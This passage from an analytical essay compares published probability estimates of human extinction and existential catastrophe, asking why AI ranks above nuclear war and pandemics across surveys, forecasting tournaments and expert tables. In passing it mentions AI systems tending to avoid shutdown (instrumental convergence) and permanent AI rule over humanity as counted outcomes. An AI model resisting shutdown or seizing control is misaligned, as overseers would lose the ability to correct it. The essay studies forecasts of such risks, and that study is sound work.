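Leslie's 30% is higher than the Oxford survey's 19%, but per century it is only a third as high. Converting to a per-century scale changes the comparison between Ord and the tournament much less. His total falls from 17 to 13 times the superforecasters', and his figure for AI falls from 26 to about 21 times theirs. Within a single source the conversion changes almost nothing, since the superforecasters' figure for AI is 5.1 times their figure for nuclear war on either scale. Time spans therefore can't explain why AI ranks first in the tournament or in Ord's table.

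An average of estimates in the same units can still mix different outcomes. Aird's spreadsheet gives a mean of 18.2% per century for eight estimates of total risk. One of the eight is Rees's 51%, which is about civilisation, and without it the mean is 13.5%. Another is a 2016 estimate of 0.2% a year that its author described as "global catastrophic risk", not extinction.

A related mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over many periods. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists this among common errors in valuing work on these dangers. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of a catastrophe within ten centuries is 89.3%. A project that cuts this century's risk to 19% lowers the ten-century figure only to 89.1%. Crediting the project with a full percentage point off the ten-century figure overstates its effect about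 sevenfold.

### Why the formula fails for AI

Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's. On that view, the hazard is low now, rises when such systems arrive, and may fall once people learn to control them, so assuming a constant hazard would misrepresent it.

Suppose two forecasters both put the risk from AI over the next 75 years at 5%, but one expects dangerous systems within 25 years and the other expects them later. The table compares their views with a constant annual risk that gives the same total. The figures for the middle period assume humanity has survived the first period.

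| | First 25 years | Next 50 years | All 75 years | 100 years, if the later rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 4% | 1% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Late arrival | 1% | 4% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Constant hazard | 1.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 6.6% |

For the forecaster who expects early arrival, the formula gives less than half the real near-term risk and more than three times the later risk. For the other forecaster, it overstates the near-term risk and understates the later risk. A government planning for the next 25 years would want to know which forecaster is right, but it can't tell from the 5% estimate they share.

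The 2023 adversarial collaboration can be used to test the assumption of a constant hazard, because participants estimated the risk of the same broad set of bad outcomes from AI over two periods. The worried group estimated 35% by 2100. A constant hazard would imply 99.6% over 1,000 years, but the group estimated 40% because its members thought most of the danger would be over by 2100. The sceptics estimated 7.6% by 2100 and 30% over 1,000 years, compared with the 64% that a constant hazard would imply.

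The formula can also make estimates agree by accident. Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 converts to 10% per century, the same as Ord's figure for AI. But Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that people could not build the relevant systems at an affordable cost by 2070, in which case most of the danger would come later. If the systems do arrive before 2070, much of the danger may have passed by then. We can't tell from his six steps how these two effects balance, so the match with Ord's figure isn't evidence that the two agree. The formula would also turn Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade into at least 65% within a century, which he may not believe.

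Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive spreads the estimated hazard over many years, but not evenly enough to justify assuming a constant annual rate. A forecaster who thinks it equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2060 still expects almost no danger before 2030 and perhaps little after 2060. A constant rate is a good approximation for asteroids. It is tolerable for nuclear war too, since the hazard jumps in a crisis like that of 1962 but nobody can say in advance which decades will have one. With AI it is safer to compare only figures that share a deadline, or to ask forecasters separately when the systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be.

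### How an assumption became a forecast

Converting a figure correctly doesn't help if nobody estimated it in the first place. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year in order to discount future benefits, which means giving them less weight the further away they are. At that rate, a benefit 100 years away counts for 0.999^(100), or 90.5%, of its value today, because there is a 9.5% chance that nobody will be left to enjoy it. Read as a forecast, the same rate would give humanity about one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years.

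Ten years later the number reappeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by a risk-communication specialist, traces what happened next. The report's main text said that Stern had "suggested" the 0.1%, which was accurate but misleading. A full-page pull quote then called it an "estimate" and said that, if it was right, human extinction was more than five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person.

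Robinson Meyer built his Atlantic article *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016) around that comparison. He put an American's chance of dying in a crash at one in 9,395 a year, or one in 120 over a lifetime. The article originally said that Stern had "estimated" the 0.1%, and credited the foundation with an estimate of 9.5% for extinction within a century.

The comparison spread quickly. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016) repeated it in Fortune within a week, and *Existential risk #1* (Symons) repeated the 9.5% figure on the bioethics site BioEdge. *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a Slashdot summary by HughPickens.com, applied the 0.1% figure only to climate change and accidental nuclear war. Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* raised the ratio from "more than five times" to at least 9.5 times.

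The correction came after a critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had only assumed the figure. The Global Priorities Project, where most of the report's authors worked, published an errata post that accepted the main point and linked to the critic. It also got The Atlantic to change its text and add a note explaining that the article had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as a scholarly estimate. The note misstated the figure as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high. Copies of the uncorrected article are still online.

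Mehta (2016), in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*, criticized the arithmetic instead. He objected to comparing a risk over 100 years with a risk over a lifetime, when the average American had about 43 years left to live. This is a fair objection to comparing 9.5% with one in 120. But over 43 years, an extinction risk of 0.1% a year comes to 4.2% and the crash risk to 0.46%, so extinction is still nine times as likely, and the real problem was the 0.1% figure.

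Mehta also noted that only two events in the past 2,000 years, both pandemics, had killed enough people to count as a global catastrophe in the report, which set the threshold at a tenth of humanity. (He gave it as 15%.) Two events in 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, the same as Stern's number, so 9.5% per century is a defensible, if very rough, frequency for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. But a given person has only about a one in ten chance of dying in such a disaster, so the personal risk is about 0.01% a year, almost exactly the same as the risk from car crashes.

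Speeches and articles still confuse definitions in the same way. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, then gave the odds as Ord's one in six, which also includes collapse and dystopia. AAP's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* repeated the definition alongside the odds. Vermeer's article in Scientific American similarly switches from forecasts of "existential risk" to a chance of extinction within one sentence.

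### What each definition lets in

The main definitions differ most over two outcomes that leave people alive: permanent rule by AI, and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

| Outcome estimated | Source | Permanent AI rule over living people | Collapse without recovery | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | Ord | Counts | Counts | 100 years |
| Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | AI Impacts surveys | Counts | Unclear | None, or 100 years |
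| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2017 survey of AI experts | Probably counts | Probably counts | None |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2022 tournament | Doesn't count | Only with that few survivors | 2100 |
| No living humans on Earth | Metaculus | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | 1 January 2100 |
| At least 95% of people lost | Metaculus | Doesn't count | Only with that many lost | 2100 |
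| More than 10% dead within five years | 2022 tournament | Doesn't count | Only with that many deaths | 2100 |

The difference between zero survivors and 5,000 matters very little. Five thousand is fewer than one in a million of the people now alive, and few disasters would kill everyone else and then stop. The gap between either threshold and existential catastrophe could be very large.

Respondents may pay less attention to the definition than the organisers do. In 2008 the median estimate for extinction from superintelligent AI was 5%. In 2017, according to Aird's database, AI experts gave 5% for extremely bad long-run effects, and in 2023 AI researchers typically gave 5% for extinction or a permanent loss of power. The later questions cover more outcomes, so people with the same views should have given higher answers. The groups were different, and the match may be a coincidence, but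 it would also appear if many people choose 5% to mean "unlikely but worrying".

### Could the definition alone put AI first?

Widening the definition from extinction to existential catastrophe raises the figures for nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and asteroids mainly by adding collapse without recovery, and the figure for AI mainly by adding permanent control over living people. Ord doesn't divide his 10% for AI between extinction and other outcomes. AI would fall to second place in a ranking by extinction if all of his 3.3% for engineered pandemics were extinction and more than two-thirds of the 10% for AI were outcomes that leave people alive, which is possible. Even if all of his 0.1% for nuclear war were extinction, AI would fall below it only if more than 99% of AI catastrophes left people alive. The wider definition might therefore explain AI's lead over engineered pandemics,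 but it can hardly explain the lead over nuclear war. In the tournament, AI ranked first even for extinction alone.

The critic James Fodor replied to Ord with much lower estimates, 0.05% for AI and 0.0002% for engineered pandemics. The AI estimate is 250 times the pandemic estimate, but Aird points out that the AI estimate is for existential catastrophe, while the pandemic estimate is for extinction. An unknown part of the gap comes from that difference in definition.

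A wider definition can also rank nuclear war above AI. Suppose someone thinks the two are equally likely to cause extinction, and sees a 1% chance that AI takes permanent control but leaves people alive. At Laplace's rate, a nuclear war within the century is about 70% likely. If one such war in 70 ended civilisation for good but left survivors, the wider definition would add the same 1% to the risk from war. If more than one in 70 did, war would rank first. The 70% includes small wars as well as all-out ones, so one in 70 is a fairly pessimistic assumption. But the order depends on whether the survivors would rebuild, which the definition doesn't settle.

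Some researchers estimate how much of the future's expected value a danger removes. This measure counts a war even if people recover but end up in a somewhat worse world. Aird lists AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of about 10% for failure to align AI, which Christiano called "kind of a random number". For all-out nuclear war, a model by David Denkenberger gives a loss of 0.29% a year, and Sandberg's adaptation of it gives 0.051%. If those rates held for a century, the losses would be 25% and 5%, so nuclear war would rank above AI on Denkenberger's version and below it on Sandberg's. Neither ranking deserves much confidence, because Denkenberger based his estimate of the damage on a survey of 31 researchers that drew seven replies, one of them his own.

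Estimators also differ over what counts as causing a catastrophe. Ord put the risk from climate change as a direct cause at 0.1%, but guessed that eliminating climate change for the century would lower the total risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. The top of that range is ten times the figure in his table. Comparing it with a direct estimate for AI would understate AI's relative importance, because AI could also make other dangers worse.

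The pairs below are the ones that readers are most likely to set side by side.

| Figures | Comparable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on AI (0.38%) and nuclear war (0.074%) | Yes | Same people, outcome and deadline |
| Ord on AI (10%) and nuclear war (0.1%) | Yes | Same author, outcome and period |
| AI specialists on AI (3%) and nuclear specialists on war (0.55%) | Partly | Same outcome and deadline, but different people |
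| Oxford survey's total (19%) and tournament experts' total (6%) | Roughly, as 20.5% and 7.6% per century | Both are for extinction, but the groups differ |
| Leslie's total (30%) and the Oxford survey's (19%) | Roughly, as 6.9% and 20.5% per century | Both are for extinction, but Leslie's risk may not be even over 500 years |
| Ord on AI (10%) and Carlsmith on AI (5%) | Only loosely | Different deadlines, and the conversion fails for AI |
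| Ord's total (1 in 6) and the superforecasters' total (1%) | No | Nobody can separate extinction from the rest of Ord's figure |
| AI specialists (3%) and AI researchers in 2023 (5%) | No | The researchers' figure includes permanent loss of power |
| Rees's total (50%) and any estimate of extinction | No | Rees meant the end of present civilisation |
| Samotsvety on AI (10%) and the superforecasters on AI (0.38%) | No | A million deaths within ten years against extinction by 2100 |
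| Stern's 0.1% a year and any estimate | No | Stern assumed it for discounting |

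## Whether AI stays first when the estimators, questions or respondents change

Rankings within a single source avoid most of the mismatches in definitions and deadlines. The table lists such rankings from 1996 to 2026. The last column shows the figure for AI divided by the highest figure for any other risk, so AI ranks first wherever the result is above 1.

| Source | Outcome and period | Top-ranked risk | AI's rank | AI ÷ highest other |
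|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction within 500 years | No ranking | – | – |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction, no deadline | Nanotechnology weapons | 4th | No figures |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation by 2100 | No ranking | – | – |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | AI and nanotechnology weapons | Joint 1st | 1 |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | A billion dead by 2100 | All wars | Joint 5th | 0.17 |
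| Oxford survey, 2008 | A million dead by 2100 | All wars | 7th | 0.10 |
| Global Challenges, 2015 | Infinite impact within 100 years | AI | 1st | 50 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | AI | 1st | 3 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2030 | Nuclear war | 3rd of 3 | 0.1 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2050 | AI | 1st of 3 | 3 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | AI | 1st | 5 |
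| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% dead by 2030 | Nuclear war | 2nd of 3 | 0.02 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% dead by 2100 | Nuclear war | 2nd | 0.53 |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | AI | 1st | 3 |
| Grilo, 2022 | Extinction, this century or later | AI | 1st | 4 |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | A million dead in one year, within ten years | War | 5th | 0.43 |
| RAND, 2024 | Several | No ranking | – | – |
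| Metaculus, 2025 | Over 95% lost by 2100 | AI | 1st of 2 | 7 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Over 10% lost by 2100 | AI | 1st of 2 | 1.1 |
| Lancet Commission, 2026 | Avoidable loss of healthy life, 2025–2100 | Obesity | 2nd at best | 0.45 |

The 2015 ratio uses the middle of AI's range, which starts at zero. Hadshar reports the superforecasters' figures for 2030 and 2050, which cover only AI, nuclear war and natural hazards.

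### Extinction, mass death and the next decade

AI ranks first or joint first for extinction and existential catastrophe in every source since 2008 that looks ahead to 2050 or later. Its estimated probability is usually three to seven times that of the next risk. The estimators agree much less about which risk comes second. It was nanotechnology in 2008, engineered disease for Ord and the tournament's specialists, and nuclear war for the superforecasters.

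AI is rated a smaller threat relative to war when the outcome is mass death rather than extinction. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their 2.13% for AI. Metaculus users rated the two about equally likely to cause mass death, and the 2008 respondents thought war six times as likely as AI to kill a billion people. The order reverses if the AI estimate comes from the AI specialists and the nuclear war estimate from the superforecasters, because the specialists gave AI a 12% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, three times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war.

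AI also ranks below some other risks in shorter-term forecasts. In 2022, the superforecasters thought that nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, and that natural hazards were four times as likely.

That ranking is probably the one most in need of an update, because the superforecasters expected AI to progress much more slowly than it has. Their forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad was ten years too late. Suppose one of them now expected everything about AI to come ten years earlier, so that the old estimate for 2040 applied to 2030. They gave no estimate for 2040, but the geometric midpoint between their estimates for 2030 (0.0001%) and 2050 (0.03%) is 0.0017%. This exceeds their 0.001% for nuclear war, so AI would become the most likely cause of extinction by 2030. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the same shift gives AI 0.09%, still below the 0.5%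 for nuclear war, which stays first. Most of the superforecasters would probably resist even moving AI into first place for extinction, since faster progress did little to raise the sceptics' estimates in the later adversarial collaboration.

The ranking changed again when the tournament asked participants how to divide money among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share on nearly every question, before and after the tournament. The exception was the superforecasters' final answer on how to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on the risks, where AI came second to nuclear war. Hadshar suggests they thought AI should get more of any money added to current spending, but nuclear war should get more if spending started from zero. This fits their view that nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause mass death.

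### Estimators who rated several dangers

Aird's database lists dozens of estimates up to May 2020, but only four of its sources give figures for both AI and another danger: the Oxford survey, the 2015 report, Ord's table and James Fodor's reply to Ord. All four rank AI first or joint first, at least if we take the middle of the 2015 report's range. Even Fodor, who thought Ord's AI figure was 200 times too high, put AI well ahead of engineered pandemics. But he covered only one route to an AI catastrophe and warned readers not to take his estimates very seriously.

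Most of the other people in the database rated only one danger, so differences between their estimates mainly reflect temperament. The AI researcher Buck Shlegeris gave 50% for an existential catastrophe from AI, and the Russian writer Alexey Turchin gave about 1% for extinction from nuclear war. We can't tell from this fiftyfold gap how either man would have ranked the two dangers.

Ord's estimates for nuclear war and AI are more useful here because he split both in the same way. In an interview that Aird quotes, he gave a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within the century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. His corresponding guesses for AI were 50% and 20%. Each AI figure is ten times the nuclear one, so his overall estimate for AI is a hundred times higher.

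A critic who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 50%, but accepts Ord's 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, gets a 1% risk from nuclear war and still ranks AI first by a factor of ten. For nuclear war to match AI, the critic would also have to raise the 2% to 20%. Luke Oman, a nuclear winter modeller, thought extinction far less likely, with a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 in the worst scenario he had helped to model.

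### Percentages or odds

After the tournament, its organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 5% figure looks stable, since an earlier online survey of 395 Americans that Aird mentions had the same median for the next 100 years.

The organisers then gave people from the same sample a different form. It listed ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the missing number in "1 in X" for each risk.

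| | Percentage form | Odds form | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

On the second form, the typical respondent thought extinction from AI less likely than a given baby growing up to be president. Few people can have seriously held both opinions, so at least one of the forms led respondents to give numbers that didn't reflect what they already believed.

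The experiment changed both the format and the examples. One reader of the results proposed testing them separately, with one form listing the rare events as percentages and another using more common events, such as rolling a five on a die. The format alone could account for some of the fall. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone expressing the same mild worry in odds would therefore choose a smaller probability, but surely not one 600,000 times smaller, so the examples probably caused most of the fall.

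It is harder to tell whether the form of the question changes the ranking of the causes as well as the size of the estimates. The medians for AI and for all causes together fell by similar factors, and AI's went from 40% of the total to 50%, which suggests that people scaled all their estimates down together. But these two medians can't show where nuclear war or disease would have ranked.

The order could change if the odds form lowers only the estimates that rest on argument. An astronomer who knows how often large asteroids hit the Earth will give the same answer on either form. The tournament's estimate for extinction from natural hazards is 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. If that stayed the same while the AI estimate fell to 1 in 30 million, the estimate for natural hazards would be 1,200 times the one for AI.

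A Forecasting Research Institute employee, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader answered that an effect could be much weaker than 600,000-fold and still be enormous. If, as that reader supposed, using odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI would become 0.00038% and the experts' 3% would become 0.0003%. The two groups' disagreement about AI would almost disappear, and both figures would be below the one for natural hazards.

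Format also affects people who only read the results. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing risks written as "1 in X" with different values of X, the format Ord used in his table.

### Who answers

The public does not seem to share the estimators' order. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, about 55% picked nuclear war, 38% climate change and 17% AI. These shares don't measure how probable people consider each cause. For example, someone who gives AI a 10% chance and three other causes 11% each would leave AI out. Still, if most people thought AI was by far the most likely cause, more than 17% would probably have picked it.

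Within the tournament, AI's lead depended partly on which forecasters are counted. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports lower estimates among participants who were good at predicting other people's answers. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put extinction from any cause at 0.4%, and the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Hadshar gives the top fifth's median for AI as 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The top fifth presumably also gave nuclear war less than the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave it. If their figure for war was lower in proportion to their total, it would be about 0.03%, and their figure for AI would be about three times as high, compared with five times among all superforecasters.

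Among the most optimistic participants, nuclear war ranks above AI. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares very low forecasts, leaving out zeros, and finds that those for nuclear war are higher. Someone who thinks both dangers are remote can still picture a nuclear war, but their estimate for AI can fall almost to zero if the premises behind the risk seem wrong. AI therefore ranks first among superforecasters because of forecasts from the middle and the more worried end of the group.

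Who chose to take part could also have affected the estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined because they did not think the risks were serious and did not expect to enjoy the exercise. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or too low.

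Some AI experts may worry less because they know less about the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training or experience, about a tenth of those contacted. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

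Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. If so, AI researchers would give higher estimates in surveys after studying the subject, and AI's lead over other sources might grow. But the causation could also run the other way, if people who find the danger plausible read more about it than people who find it silly.

The survey's numbers are consistent with this second reading. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. A few safety researchers could have produced most of this correlation. There were apparently only seven in the survey, since all their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, and they came mainly from the fellowship where Field carried out the project. On a five-point scale, they scored about 1.8 points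 lower than the others on the claim that people overstate the risks. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, they alone would create a correlation of about 0.2, even if the two answers were unrelated among everyone else.

Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to distinguish from chance. This counts against simple ignorance as the explanation, though five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a literature. The survey covered only AI, so we can't tell from it whether better-informed researchers would rank AI above nuclear war.

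Self-selection can be far stronger than in Field's sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, was 70%. That condition makes the figure higher than an unconditional forecast, but the self-selected audience surely raises it more.

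People who announce their odds publicly are the most self-selected group of estimators. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. None of these estimates comes with a figure for another danger. Hinton said that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

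Two people in the article did compare AI with other dangers, and they disagreed. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, called an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". LeCun's remark is compatible with AI ranking first for extinction, because a nuclear holocaust could leave billions alive. The superforecasters also considered a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity (4%) more likely than extinction from AI (0.38%). But in 2024 LeCun put the risk from AI below 0.01% and thought an asteroid was more likely to wipe out humanity.

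### Which row a death belongs in

The ranking also depends on whether estimators count deaths from an AI-designed pathogen under AI or under engineered disease. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the AI risk the superforecasters estimated involves engineered pathogens, 20% nuclear weapons and 40% something else.

| | Counted by who causes it | Counted by what kills people | Counted under both |
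|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 0.152% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 0.162% | 0.162% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.150% | 0.150% |
| Sum | 0.464% | 0.464% | 0.692% |

In the first column, AI's risk is five times the next highest. In the second column, AI falls to second place and the three risks are nearly equal, even though everyone's opinions are the same. AI is first in the third column too, but the sum is inflated by half.

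The larger AI's lead over another risk, the more of AI's risk has to be counted under the other risk instead before AI falls behind. If AI's figure is *r* times the other's, AI falls behind once more than (1 − 1/*r*)/2 of its risk is moved. Ord and the tournament's specialists put AI's risk three times as high as that of engineered disease, so the threshold is a third. It is 40% for the superforecasters, who put AI's risk five times as high as that of nuclear war, and 5% for the Lancet Commission, which puts AI only 11% above nuclear conflict.

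A third is a reasonable share for disease, since RAND's researchers considered disease one of the more plausible ways for an AI system to kill everyone.

Risk can also move from engineered pandemics to AI. If half of Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics comes from people using AI to design the pathogen, and an estimator counts those cases under AI, as the Lancet Commission did, AI rises to 11.7% and engineered pandemics fall to 1.7%.

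Counting risk by cause and counting it by weapon are both valid. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI developers needs to know how much risk would disappear without dangerous AI, while one deciding whether to stockpile vaccines needs to know how much would disappear without engineered disease. Deaths that AI causes through an engineered disease belong in both figures. Adding the figures together would count those deaths twice, and it would also be a mistake to compare a source that counts by cause with one that counts by weapon.

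### How many separate opinions there are

Nine of the exercises in the first table rank AI, counting the tournament's two groups as one exercise, but they are not nine independent pieces of evidence. Bostrom, or researchers at the institute he directed, produced or helped to produce the lists of 2002, 2008, 2015 and 2020. The Lancet Commission and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* took their AI probabilities from the tournament, and Grilo started from Metaculus. That leaves four groups (Bostrom and his institute, the tournament, Metaculus and Samotsvety), and many of the people in them read the same arguments and one another's figures.

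Such overlap makes the average of the estimates less informative. If *n* equally good estimates have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their mean is as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. Nine estimates are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and to about 3.5 if it is 0.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for these sources, but their shared authors and data make a low value implausible.

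People also adjust their figures to take account of each other's. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he gave 10% to 20% after allowing for what others thought. Rohin Shah's early estimate of about 5% for one kind of AI catastrophe was his view before any such adjustment. Averaging Hinton's adjusted figure with those of the people he deferred to counts their opinions twice.

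Copying estimates also spreads mistakes. Aird records Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.05%, while Hadshar's comparison table has 0.0005%. Someone probably converted 0.05% to the fraction 0.0005 and then added a percent sign. Fodor's estimate for engineered pandemics is 0.0002%, so the mistake would make the AI estimate 2.5 times as large as that instead of 250 times. Aird's database also contains errors. It gives the 2015 figure for synthetic biology as 0.0001%, a hundredth of the figure in the original report. It also lists a 0.5% chance of an infinite impact from ecological catastrophe, although Pamlin and Armstrong gave that number only for crossing the threshold. A reader who relied on the database would think that ecological catastrophe ranked second to AI in 2015.

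The superforecasters are the best available check from outside these circles. Few of them had ties to effective altruism, and they thought every human-made danger much less likely than the specialists did, but they also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction by 2100. However, they gave their final answers after months of reading the specialists' arguments, and the few people who found the whole subject unconvincing did not take part.
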